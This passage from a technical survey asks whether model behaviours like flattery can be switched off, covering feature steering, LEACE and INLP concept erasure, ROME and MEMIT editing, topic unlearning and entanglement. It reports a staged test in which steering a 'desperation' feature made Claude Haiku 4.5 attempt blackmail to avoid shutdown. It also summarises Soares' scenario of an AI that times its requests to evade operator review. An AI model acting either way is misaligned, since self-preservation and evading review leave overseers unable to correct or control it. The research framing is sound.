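Jørgensen and Hansen replied in May 2026 with better labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens that activated the feature predicted the tag. They discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, as well as rare tags, and kept the 50 best matches. They clamped each feature in the larger Gemma model at a strength chosen for that feature. With the tags from several forums, the overall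 scores roughly matched AxBench's figure for LoRA, though prompting still did better.

It is hard to tell which change produced the gain. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features, and they count setting a strength for each feature as an improvement. But Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for every concept. If so, individual strengths explain little of the gain, and the choice of features and labels probably explains more. Some of the gain must also come from easier concepts, because prompting improved with the new tags too. The LoRA figure comes from AxBench's original concepts, so the two methods were not tested on the same set of concepts.

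The grades for including the concept are better evidence for the reply. On these grades alone, clamping nearly matched prompting with the same tags, so the features did control the topics that their new labels named. Clamping fell behind mostly on following the instruction and writing well. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and doubt its value in products, though they think it useful for checking what a feature means. Both studies tested how well a feature puts a topic into an answer. A developer who wants to turn flattery off needs to remove a behaviour, and neither result is much evidence about whether features can do that.

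### A narrow range of useful strengths

An independent experimenter tried to repeat the Golden Gate demonstration on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using the Eiffel Tower instead of the bridge. The chosen feature, in a middle layer, had a highest natural activation of 4.77. Strengths above 20, about four times that value, almost always produced gibberish. It is unclear why Claude 3 Sonnet stayed coherent at ten times its feature's natural maximum.

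Even the workable strengths depended on the prompt. When asked who it was, the Eiffel Tower Llama claimed at strength 8 to be a large metal structure, but at strength 11 it produced repetitive nonsense. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 but clearly mentioned the tower at 11. No single setting worked for both prompts, which is a failure of reach. On average, the best strength was about half the typical length of the activations at that layer, or η ≈ 0.5 in Raj's measure.

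At that strength, the experimenter graded answers to 400 instructions on AxBench's scale. The steered model averaged 1.03 for including the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Its overall score was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for the same model with a written instruction to mention the tower. Clamping the feature instead of adding its direction brought the tower into more answers without lowering the other grades, contrary to the result in AxBench. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features in four layers at once was hardly better than steering one. The experiment covered one concept in one model, so the disagreement about clamping remains open.

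### What activates a feature and what the feature causes

A feature's label describes the texts on which the feature is active, but the network may not use the feature in the way the label suggests. For example, in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), working at Anthropic, asked a model for the colour of grass in one word. Using a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, they found two features, A and B, that both seemed to mean "green". The features were active on the same token, in similar layers and on similar texts, and both directly favoured green-related words in the output. Inhibiting feature B changed the answer from green to red, but inhibiting feature A did nothing.

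The later features that each one connects to explained the result. Feature A mainly feeds features for hex codes, the six-character codes that programmers use for colours. Feature B feeds features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The researchers therefore asked for the hex value of green, and inhibiting feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). Feature A did work as a switch, but for a different behaviour from the one its label suggested.

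Goel and colleagues then tested whether such connections help in general. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in each of which only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to work. The score is the rank of the correct feature, rescaled so that 0 means first place and 1 means last:

normalized rank = (rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

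Guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. Downstream connections helped, but with four candidates, a score of 0.355 still means the correct feature ranked about second on average. There were only a few groups, and Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

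Choosing the wrong feature can also mislead a safety audit. The same researchers tested several features related to "desperation" in Claude Haiku 4.5, in a staged scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognises the test and refuses. Turning up one feature made it attempt blackmail, while turning up the others had no effect. Judging by their connections, the effective feature was related to acting on desperation and the others only to discussing it. An auditor who tried only one of the others would have wrongly concluded that desperation made no difference.

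*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why observation alone cannot show whether a feature controls a behaviour. If two numbers in a model's activations are always equal on ordinary text, and only the second affects whether the model flatters, then the first also predicts flattery perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect on flattery. Ordinary text cannot reveal this difference because the two numbers never separate. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that two models can behave identically on every observed prompt and still respond differently when someone pushes their activations in a direction in which they never vary across those prompts.

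Their remedy is to use the model's gradient, which measures how much the output would change for a tiny change in each activation. If F is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, and Δ is the planned change to the activations, then the predicted effect is

effect ≈ average of Δ · (gradient of F)

over the prompts. This takes one extra computation per prompt. In one example, Gemma 2 completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Setting the top-ranked feature to 0 barely altered that figure, even though it changed the activations four times as much as removing the feature in 23rd place. Removing the latter raised the probability to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, so it is an illustration and not a typical case.

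Broader tests gave similar results. Across four models, the gradient correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer in 91–97% of cases. Predictions based on a feature's statistical association with the answer were right in only 17–35%. These rates are below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong, and many features were inactive at the one token position used for these predictions. The tasks were mostly short questions about facts, words and arithmetic, so the figures may differ for flattery or refusal. The gradient is also most accurate for small changes. At five times a feature's maximum activation, the strength used in the sycophantic-praise experiment, its predictions were very inaccurate for most features.

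Jørgensen and Hansen succeeded even though they chose their features largely by association with tags. This surprised them, and their method worked almost as well without the step that checked a feature's likely effect on the output. Their result is compatible with the argument of Guo and colleagues, who claim only that association does not guarantee an effect. Association may be a better guide for topics such as baseball, where a feature that responds to the topic often helps to produce it, than for behaviours such as acting on desperation.

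Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, also build downstream effects into the features during training. They train the features at each layer to predict those at the next, working backwards from the model's output. In eight small models, features in neighbouring layers corresponded more closely than they did with comparable methods. The training directly rewards that correspondence, so Kaneko and colleagues rely mainly on interventions to judge whether the features affect the output.

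## The case for permanent switches: erasing concepts and editing weights

Steering and clamping do not change a model's weights, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model unsteered and get the original behaviour back. A permanent switch would change the model itself, either by removing information the behaviour needs or by rewriting the weights that produce it.

To agree with a user who thinks Sydney is Australia's capital, a model has to carry information about that opinion from the question to the answer. If that information were removed, the answer could not depend on the opinion. Concept erasure tries to remove it by transforming activations so that nobody can read a chosen concept from them.

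### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method that repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations. For a concept with two values, the classifier amounts to a direction w, which we can give length 1.
2. Project that direction out of every activation x. Now w · x is 0 for every input, so the classifier has nothing to go on.
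3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and stop when no classifier does better than guessing.

The vectors for which w · x = 0 form the classifier's null space, which gives the method its name, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Ravfogel and colleagues tried it on word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling stereotypically male words from stereotypically female ones fell from 100% to 49.3%.

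Each round of INLP also removes any other information that lay along the deleted direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one well-chosen projection hides gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changes the rest of the representation less. INLP removes even more than it needs to when a concept has many values. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues used it to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT. Twenty rounds removed 360 dimensions and still left a classifier able to predict the tags better than chance, while their own method removed 17 dimensions.

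### LEACE and its theorem

That method, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, rests on a theorem about when linear erasure is complete. Let Z be 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for a candid one, and let p be the share of flattering answers. The covariance between the activations and Z is then

Cov(x, Z) = p(1 − p) × (mean flattering activation − mean candid activation)

so it is zero exactly when the two groups have the same mean. The theorem states that this is also exactly when no linear predictor b + w · x can beat a constant, whichever convex loss measures its errors. (Convex losses include squared error and cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers.)

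One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. Under a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least the loss of the group's average prediction. For a linear predictor, that average is the prediction at the group's mean. If both groups have the same mean, they have the same average prediction, so a constant predictor that always outputs this value does at least as well. Conversely, if the means differ, adding a small linear term in the direction of the difference to the best constant predictor lowers its cross-entropy, so a linear predictor can do better than any constant one.

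Many transformations make the means equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

- x is the original activation, r(x) the edited one and E[x] the mean over all the data.
- W is the whitening matrix, the (pseudo)inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix. Multiplying by W gives every direction in which the data varies a variance of 1 and removes correlations between coordinates.
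- P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the concept. In symbols, these directions are the column space of WΣ, where Σ holds the covariance of each coordinate with Z.
- W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which undoes the whitening.

For a two-valued concept, P keeps at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out.

Suppose that two flattering answers produce the activations (14, −1) and (2, 7), and two candid ones produce (−14, 1) and (−2, −7). The overall mean is (0, 0). The coordinates have variances of 100 and 25 and are uncorrelated, so W divides the first by 10 and the second by 5. The group means are (8, 3) and (−8, −3), so the covariance with Z is ¼ × (16, 6) = (4, 1.5). Whitening turns this into (0.4, 0.3), which points along the unit vector (0.8, 0.6). The first activation then goes through these steps:

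1. Whiten (14, −1) to get (1.4, −0.2).
2. Project. The component along (0.8, 0.6) is 1.4 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, which gives (0.8, 0.6).
3. Undo the whitening to get (8, 3).
4. Subtract this from the original to get (6, −4).

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | (14, −1) | (6, −4) |
| Flattering | (2, 7) | (−6, 4) |
| Candid | (−14, 1) | (−6, 4) |
| Candid | (−2, −7) | (6, −4) |

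The two groups now occupy the same two points, and the mean squared change is 73. Projecting out the line between the group means would also have made the means equal, but with a mean squared change of about 91.

Since r only multiplies x by a fixed matrix and adds a constant, a developer can make the erasure part of the model by merging r into the weight matrix that is applied to x next.

### Where linear erasure works

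Concept erasure has had a clear success in document search. Search engines often use embedding models, which turn each document into a vector so that similar documents lie close together. German and French summaries of the same Swiss court case should be neighbours, but the vectors also encode language, which can outweigh content. Fan, Tian and colleagues used LEACE to erase the language information from the vectors (*The Medium Is Not the Message*, 2025). In one multilingual search test, the share of documents whose nearest neighbour was the correct counterpart rose from 0.18 to 0.83. Erasing information about a text's source, such as newspaper or congressional bill, also improved the grouping of documents by topic for all ten models they tried. Scores on unrelated search benchmarks did not fall.

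This task suits linear erasure unusually well. The German and French summaries differed in language almost entirely along one direction, and the search only compares vectors by their dot products, so there are no later layers that could recover the language from the remaining information.

Belrose and colleagues tried the harder task of erasing part of speech at every layer of a language model, which they call concept scrubbing. They fitted the layers in order, because erasing a concept at one layer changes the activations at the next. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no effect. The models evidently depend on part-of-speech information, such as noun or verb, to predict text.

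Erasing concepts to prevent flattery could cause the same problem. A model with no trace of the user's opinion could not flatter the user by agreeing with it, but it also could not explain why the opinion was wrong.

### Traces that linear methods leave behind

After Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from the embeddings, a small nonlinear network still recovered it with 85.0% accuracy. A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose flattering answers have activations of −3 and 3, and candid ones have activations of −1 and 1. Both groups have a mean of 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but every flattering answer can still be identified by checking whether its activation has an absolute value above 2. A transformer's feed-forward blocks can easily compute a test like this.

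Even the linear guarantee covers only convex losses, which do not include accuracy. Suppose the flattering answers have activations of −1, −1 and 2, and the candid ones have activations of 1, 1 and −2. Both means are 0, but a threshold at zero still classifies two thirds of the answers correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about linear scores that rank examples.

The guarantee also covers only the data as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender may be unreadable across all professions and still readable among nurses. This may explain a result from Belrose and colleagues, who erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies and used a classifier to predict each person's profession. A measure of how differently the classifier treated men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy dropped only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier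 to the edited vectors, the measure rose again to 0.158.

Nonlinear erasure aims to make the whole distributions match, not just their means. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do this with LEOPARD, which learns an orthogonal projection that makes the groups as hard to tell apart as possible. For two groups, it minimises the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

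where the similarity of two vectors falls from 1 towards 0 as they move apart. With the similarity function they use, the true value is zero only if the distributions are identical. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, trading preservation against erasure. A combined version applies LEACE first, because training on this measure alone may leave the means slightly different.

A projection can only discard directions, which can be wasteful. In the one-dimensional example, LEOPARD would have to delete the only axis, and whether the activation was positive or negative would disappear along with the flattery. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, avoid this with a pair of networks. An encoder turns the activation x into a code z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z and the concept's value c. Training minimises

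reconstruction error + λ × (statistical dependence between z and c)

where λ sets the weight of the second term. In the example, the ideal code is just the sign. It reveals nothing about flattery, but together with the label "flattering" or "candid" it is enough to rebuild the activation exactly. Supplying the other label converts one kind of activation into the other, so 3 becomes 1. This comes closer to a two-position switch than erasure alone.

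Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the concept, then no reader, even a nonlinear one, can recover the concept from z, and z keeps as much other information as any code independent of the concept could. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else worth keeping. If flattering answers also tend to be warm, warmth partly predicts flattery, and no method can preserve one perfectly while erasing the other. The guarantee describes an ideal result that training on a finite sample may not reach, although the method outperformed the other methods in their tests.

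### Erasing information without stopping the behaviour

None of these results shows a chatbot that has stopped flattering. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) came closest in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, which tested seven traits, including sycophancy and hallucination. In three chat models, a newly trained linear classifier could distinguish activations that expressed a trait from those that expressed its opposite with 89.3% accuracy. LEACE reduced this to 66.3% and INLP to 66.9%, while removing random directions barely changed it. The remaining accuracy is not surprising, since they fitted each eraser on only 120 examples and tested it on new ones. They generated no answers after the erasure, so its effect on behaviour is unknown.

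Perfect erasure might not have helped either. LEACE shifts the means of the flattering and candid activations to the overall average. If 90% of the answers in the data are flattering, that average is nine tenths of the way from the candid mean to the flattering one, and later layers could then produce flattery on every question. Erasure makes a model treat the two cases alike, but a developer who wants candour also has to specify that the model should treat candour as the normal case.

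### A layer as a store of keys and values

Model editing does specify the new output. The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME treats a feed-forward block as a memory. The block's first matrix and its pattern detectors turn the incoming activation into a key vector k, which identifies the subject. The second matrix, which this literature also calls W, turns the key into a value v = Wk, which holds what the model recalls about that subject.

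Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", scrambled the embeddings of the subject's name so that it no longer answered "Seattle", and then restored single activations to see which brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an important site was the middle feed-forward blocks at the last token of the subject's name.

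To make the Space Needle stand in Paris, an editor needs a new matrix Ŵ that maps the Space Needle's key k\* to a new value v\* and otherwise changes as little as possible. Write D = Ŵ − W for the change. The editor minimises the average of |Dk|² over keys from ordinary text, subject to Dk\* = v\* − Wk\*. If C is the average of kkᵀ over those keys, that average equals the trace of DCDᵀ. Setting the derivative of the constrained problem to zero gives

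DC = Λk\*ᵀ

for some vector Λ. Multiplying by C⁻¹ on the right, and using the symmetry of C, gives the update

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The constraint then determines Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one. It changes the value of any other key k by Λ × (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, so the side effects depend on how much k overlaps with k\*.

ROME gets k\* by running the model on the subject's name after 50 random snippets of text and averaging the resulting keys. It finds v\* by gradient descent, looking for a value that makes the model answer "Paris" without altering how it completes "Space Needle is a". A toy version with two-dimensional vectors shows the rest. Let the two entries of a value measure support for Seattle and Paris, and take

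W = [1.5, 0; 0, 0], C = [2, 0; 0, 1], k\* = (2, 1), v\* = (0, 3)

where a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. The old value is Wk\* = (3, 0), which means Seattle. C⁻¹k\* is (1, 1), and its product with k\* is 3, so Λ = ((0, 3) − (3, 0))/3 = (−1, 1). Adding the update gives Ŵ = [0.5, −1; 1, 1].

| Landmark | Key | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
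| Pike Place Market | (2, −1) | (3, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Smith Tower | (2, −2) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |

The edited weights place the Space Needle in Paris. The output for Smith Tower is unchanged because its key has no overlap with (1, 1), but the output for Pike Place Market has shifted slightly towards France.

### Efficacy, generalisation and locality

Editing research has three standard scores. For their dataset CounterFact, which pairs true facts with false replacements, Meng and colleagues define them as follows:

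- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one on the edited prompt.
- Generalisation is the same share on paraphrases of that prompt.
- Locality, or specificity, is the share of prompts about similar subjects, such as other Seattle landmarks, on which the original answer is still the more probable one.

Efficacy and generalisation together correspond roughly to completeness and reach, and locality to specificity. Meng and colleagues made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, with these results:

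| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME lost under three points of locality, whereas fine-tuning (ordinary further training) spread the new answer to many neighbours. The scores are lenient, since the new answer only has to beat one particular alternative. The edits also work in only one direction. A model that now places the Space Needle in Paris may still name it as Seattle's iconic landmark, because the model stores that association separately. Other rewordings can also make edits fail.

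### Does finding a fact help to change it?

ROME seemed to confirm that causal tracing finds where models store facts, since editing the place it indicated changed the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by tracing 652 facts individually in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. ROME's successor, MEMIT, edits layers 4 to 9 of that model. Many of the facts appeared to lie elsewhere, for example in layers 16 to 20, but editing layers 4 to 9 still changed them.

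To measure an edit's success, they took the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Facts with stronger traces at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit there, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

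ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues also repeated the analysis with other editing methods and goals, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. One of those goals was to erase a fact by making the true answer improbable, which is closer to switching something off. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute.

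*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how a rank-one edit can change a model's answer whether or not the edited weights ever held the fact. The edit can activate a dormant pathway, one that the model does not normally use for that fact. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that the best possible edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the behaviour was stored at the edited location.

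Others defend localisation but want better methods. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that edits should target the components that look up a fact, rather than those found by tracing the output, and that such edits should be harder to bypass. These disputes are hard to settle because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, and comparing two localisation methods only shows whether they agree. *LACUNA* (2026) chooses which weights will store certain knowledge before training the model on it, so researchers can test localisation methods against a known answer.

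Tracing does appear to find roughly the right area to edit. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Both tracing and trial edits identified early and middle feed-forward blocks at the last token of the subject, as in ordinary transformers. The best layers to edit overlapped with the traced layers but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers by trying them. This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing a particular fact gives almost no information about the best layer for editing that fact.

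The dispute matters a great deal to a developer who wants the old knowledge gone, and perhaps little to one who only wants a different answer. An edit that overrides a fact from another layer may leave the original in place, as Knight left the old Power Peg code on its eighth server, and erased knowledge sometimes comes back.

### From single facts to thousands of edits

ROME changes one fact at a time. MEMIT writes many facts at once and spreads them over several layers, and AlphaEdit restricts the update to protect what the model already knows. Both can fail after thousands of edits in a row, damaging the model along the way. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, trace the problem to a feedback loop. If C is the identity matrix, the size of the weight matrix after edit n is

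|Wₙ|² = |Wₙ₋₁|² + (|new value|² − |old value|²) / |k\*|²

New values tend to be longer than the ones they replace, so the matrix grows. A larger matrix leads the editor to choose still longer values, and the growth becomes roughly exponential. Their remedy takes one line of code, which rescales each new value to the length typical of edits to the original model. Across their experiments, this raised average editing success from 51.9% to 89.3%. They also applied all 20,877 edits in CounterFact, one after another, to Llama 3 8B:

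| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.2 | 9.4 | 89.8 |
| MEMIT | 51.0 | 51.0 | 49.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.3 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Rescaled values | 98.0 | 82.7 | 60.4 |

MEMIT's scores are at chance level. With rescaling, nearly all the edits hold, but locality falls by almost 30 points. *KLOD* (2026), which focuses on locality, reports the best locality scores among the methods it compares, but on CounterFact they are only 44.75 for a Llama model and 29.45 for a Qwen model after 3,000 edits.

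These methods may not carry over to behaviours. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most editing research concerns facts, because a fact has a clear subject, relation and answer, and that it is not yet known whether other kinds of learning follow the same pattern. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME and other editors to moral judgements, and takes ROME's key from the phrase that describes the action. Flattery has no such phrase, so an editor would need a key shared by all flattering situations and no others. Finding that key is much the same problem as finding a clean direction for flattery.

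### Erasing whole topics

Knowledge of a topic such as virology lies between a fact and a behaviour, because it has recognisable subjects but far too many to edit individually. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) tested ways of erasing 18 topics, from Harry Potter to cannabis, from two small chat models. One method, RMU, trains the model to turn its activations on the topic into noise. Another, CRISP, trains it to suppress sparse-autoencoder features that are active mainly on the topic. A third, SNMF, finds similar features by factorising the activations and removes their directions from the weights.

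All three work on feed-forward blocks. Suslik and colleagues argue that part of the knowledge is already present in the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. Their addition, EMBER, splits the embeddings into features shared by small groups of tokens. It then subtracts the features that belong to the topic, so that "Hogwarts" keeps the rest of its vector but loses its link to Harry Potter. It changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary per topic. These are the percentages of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly after erasure:

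| Method | Erased topic, multiple choice | Erased topic, open questions | Similar topics, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8 | 4.2 | 78.0 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 4.8 | 76.6 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9 | 10.8 | 79.2 |
| SNMF | 43.8 | 10.7 | 75.1 |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1 | 6.7 | 76.4 |

Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions. After CRISP alone, the model could hardly answer open questions about the erased topic but often picked the right multiple-choice option, so it still had some of the knowledge. Adding EMBER brought multiple-choice scores close to guessing and slightly reduced the harm to similar topics. When added to CRISP, however, it also made the model better at answering open questions about the erased topic. Combining SNMF with EMBER also made the knowledge harder to relearn.

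On these tests, erasing a topic from a small model is now fairly effective. No one has shown that a behaviour such as flattery can be permanently removed as effectively. How much other knowledge is lost during erasure also depends on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports an experiment that varied only the model, keeping the data and the three erasure algorithms the same. With each algorithm, models in which the unwanted knowledge was more separate from the rest lost less of what they were supposed to retain.

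## The case that trained networks are too entangled

Ordinary training puts little pressure on a network to become modular, so two networks can produce the same output with very different internal parts. Sceptics think this lack of pressure is why steering one behaviour tends to disturb others.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws a picture, in this case a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, an experiment that evolved networks through open-ended search. The researchers trained the second with gradient descent, the standard method, to draw the same skull. They then displayed each hidden neuron's values as a picture. The evolved network was close to modular, while the trained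 one was fractured and entangled. A fractured network splits one concept into disconnected pieces and uses them in different contexts. To illustrate entanglement, Kumar and colleagues imagine neurons that change both a person's hair colour and the foliage behind them.

Each of these networks knows only one picture. A language model has to handle far more varied text, so it may gain more from reusing one good component, and Kumar and colleagues present their hypothesis about large models as a possibility to investigate. But their result shows that good output is no evidence of tidy parts. A flag for flattery would need quite a lot of tidiness:

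| What the network would need | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| A separate location for flattery | Any change to flattery also changes something else |
| Weak coupling to other parts | Turning flattery off disturbs refusal or brevity |
| A single path to the output | The model stops saying "Yes" but still praises the question |
| No substitute path | Another part produces flattery once the first is off |
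| The same meaning in every context | The part flatters in geography but does something useful in medicine |

Fracturing gives flattery several paths and ready substitutes, and entanglement couples it to other behaviours.

### How weak the coupling has to be

No useful part of a network is completely isolated, so a switch has to work despite some coupling. In 1962 the economist Herbert Simon used an imaginary building to work out what weak coupling does and does not guarantee. The building has thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows between cubicles i and j per degree of difference. If we list the cubicles room by room, the large rates form blocks along the diagonal of the matrix of rates, and every rate outside the blocks is below a small number ε. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Within hours,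 each room settles at its own temperature almost independently of the others. Over several days the rooms affect one another, but only through their average temperatures.

In a transformer, layers take the place of hours. Suppose a developer adds 1 to the flattery signal at an early layer, and the addition stays in the residual stream. If each later layer adds ε times that amount to the refusal signal, refusal has shifted by Lε after L layers. With ε = 0.01, the shift is 0.05 after 5 layers and 0.4 after 40. Two behaviours can therefore look independent in a test that covers a few layers and still interfere by the end of the network.

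Simon's heat equations are also linear, while a transformer is nonlinear. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that nonlinearity makes it doubtful whether anyone can separate the influences of connected subsystems, because small differences can have large effects. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal exceeds 1. Adding 0.4 to the signal does not change the response to a prompt that starts at 0.3, but it makes the model refuse a prompt that starts at 0.8, which it would otherwise have answered.

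Simon believed that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature because complex things form faster when they are built from stable parts. This gives some reason to expect evolved systems to be nearly decomposable, but it may not apply to gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights at once and does not need stable parts along the way.

### Superposition and overlapping directions

Superposition can couple even unrelated behaviours, because the feature directions are only nearly orthogonal, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes.

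Let vᵢ and vⱼ be the unit directions of two features, and let h · vⱼ be the readout of the second. Steering along the first gives

(h + αvᵢ) · vⱼ = h · vⱼ + α(vᵢ · vⱼ)

so the second readout moves by α times the overlap. To find the typical overlap of two random directions, rotate the space until vᵢ lies along the first axis. The overlap is then just the first coordinate of vⱼ. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the typical overlap is 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions, the size of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. A push of length 10 moves an unrelated readout by about 0.16. Even among a million random directions, the largest overlap with vᵢ would be only about 0.08.

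Arranging the directions more cleverly would hardly reduce the average. The matrix of all overlaps between N unit directions has trace N and at most d nonzero eigenvalues, so its squared entries add up to at least N²/d. Leaving out the N ones on the diagonal, the mean squared overlap between different directions is at least

(N − d) / (d(N − 1))

which is close to 1/d when N is much larger than d. These small overlaps can add up. If 300 unrelated features are active at once, each with a value of 1, together they typically shift another readout by √300/64, or 0.27. A later layer can ignore that if it responds only to clearly larger values.

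Chance overlap is therefore a minor problem for any one pair of behaviours, but related concepts overlap much more. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied how a model with 3,584 dimensions handles medical messages. They computed one direction that separates dangerous cases from harmless ones, and another that separates the dangers the model reported from those it missed. The overlap between the two directions was 0.50, about 30 times what chance would produce.

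A developer who knows which direction to protect can remove this kind of overlap by steering along vᵢ − (vᵢ · vⱼ)vⱼ instead of vᵢ. With an overlap of 0.5, each unit of α then moves the target readout by 0.75 and the protected one by 0. But this correction applies only to the layer where the developer steers. Suppose a later neuron adds max(0, harm − agreement) to the refusal signal, and the directions for harm, agreement and refusal are all at right angles. Subtracting 2 from agreement has these effects:

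| Prompt | Harm | Agreement | Added refusal before | Added refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline request | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Geography question | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Refusal rises on the first prompt even though the steering vector has no overlap with the refusal direction. This side effect does not appear on the second prompt. Nobody could predict from the directions alone whether it would appear, because that depends on what the later neuron computes.

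### Behaviours with no part of their own

In his essay "Deep Deceptiveness" (2023), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that some behaviours have no component to switch off. On his account, a capable AI would need no dedicated part for deception. It would deceive its operators because doing so happens to serve its goals and it is good at noticing what serves them.

He illustrates this with an invented AI that sends experiments to a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it to cut off any thought that resembles the beginnings of deception. Human operators review long instructions, which causes delays, but the AI cannot think about avoiding review. So it uses a technique that has worked on other hard problems and translates the situation into an abstract graph, in which the operators are nodes. By searching the graph, it finds that it can avoid the delays by sending the instructions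 on a certain weekday, after a dozen or so smaller requests. The plan evades review, yet no single step resembles what the developers trained against. They could prevent it by removing the AI's ability to restate problems in a new form, but the AI needs that ability for most of its useful work.

We can make a similar argument about flattery. To correct a mistaken user tactfully, a model must track what the user believes and anticipate how they will react. A model that can do both can also flatter the user whenever flattery is rewarded. Simon noticed something comparable in economics, where most industries trade with only a few others but consumption is tied to nearly all of them.

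The argument depends on whether flattery involves anything beyond these general skills, such as a learned tendency to use them to please people. The steering experiments suggest that current models do have such a tendency, since pushing a model along one direction makes it more or less flattering while it can still hold a conversation. This would not persuade Soares, who expects suppression to look easy in weaker systems and to fail once a system can find less direct routes to the same end. His argument is therefore hard to test on present models, and success on short questions is only weak evidence against it.

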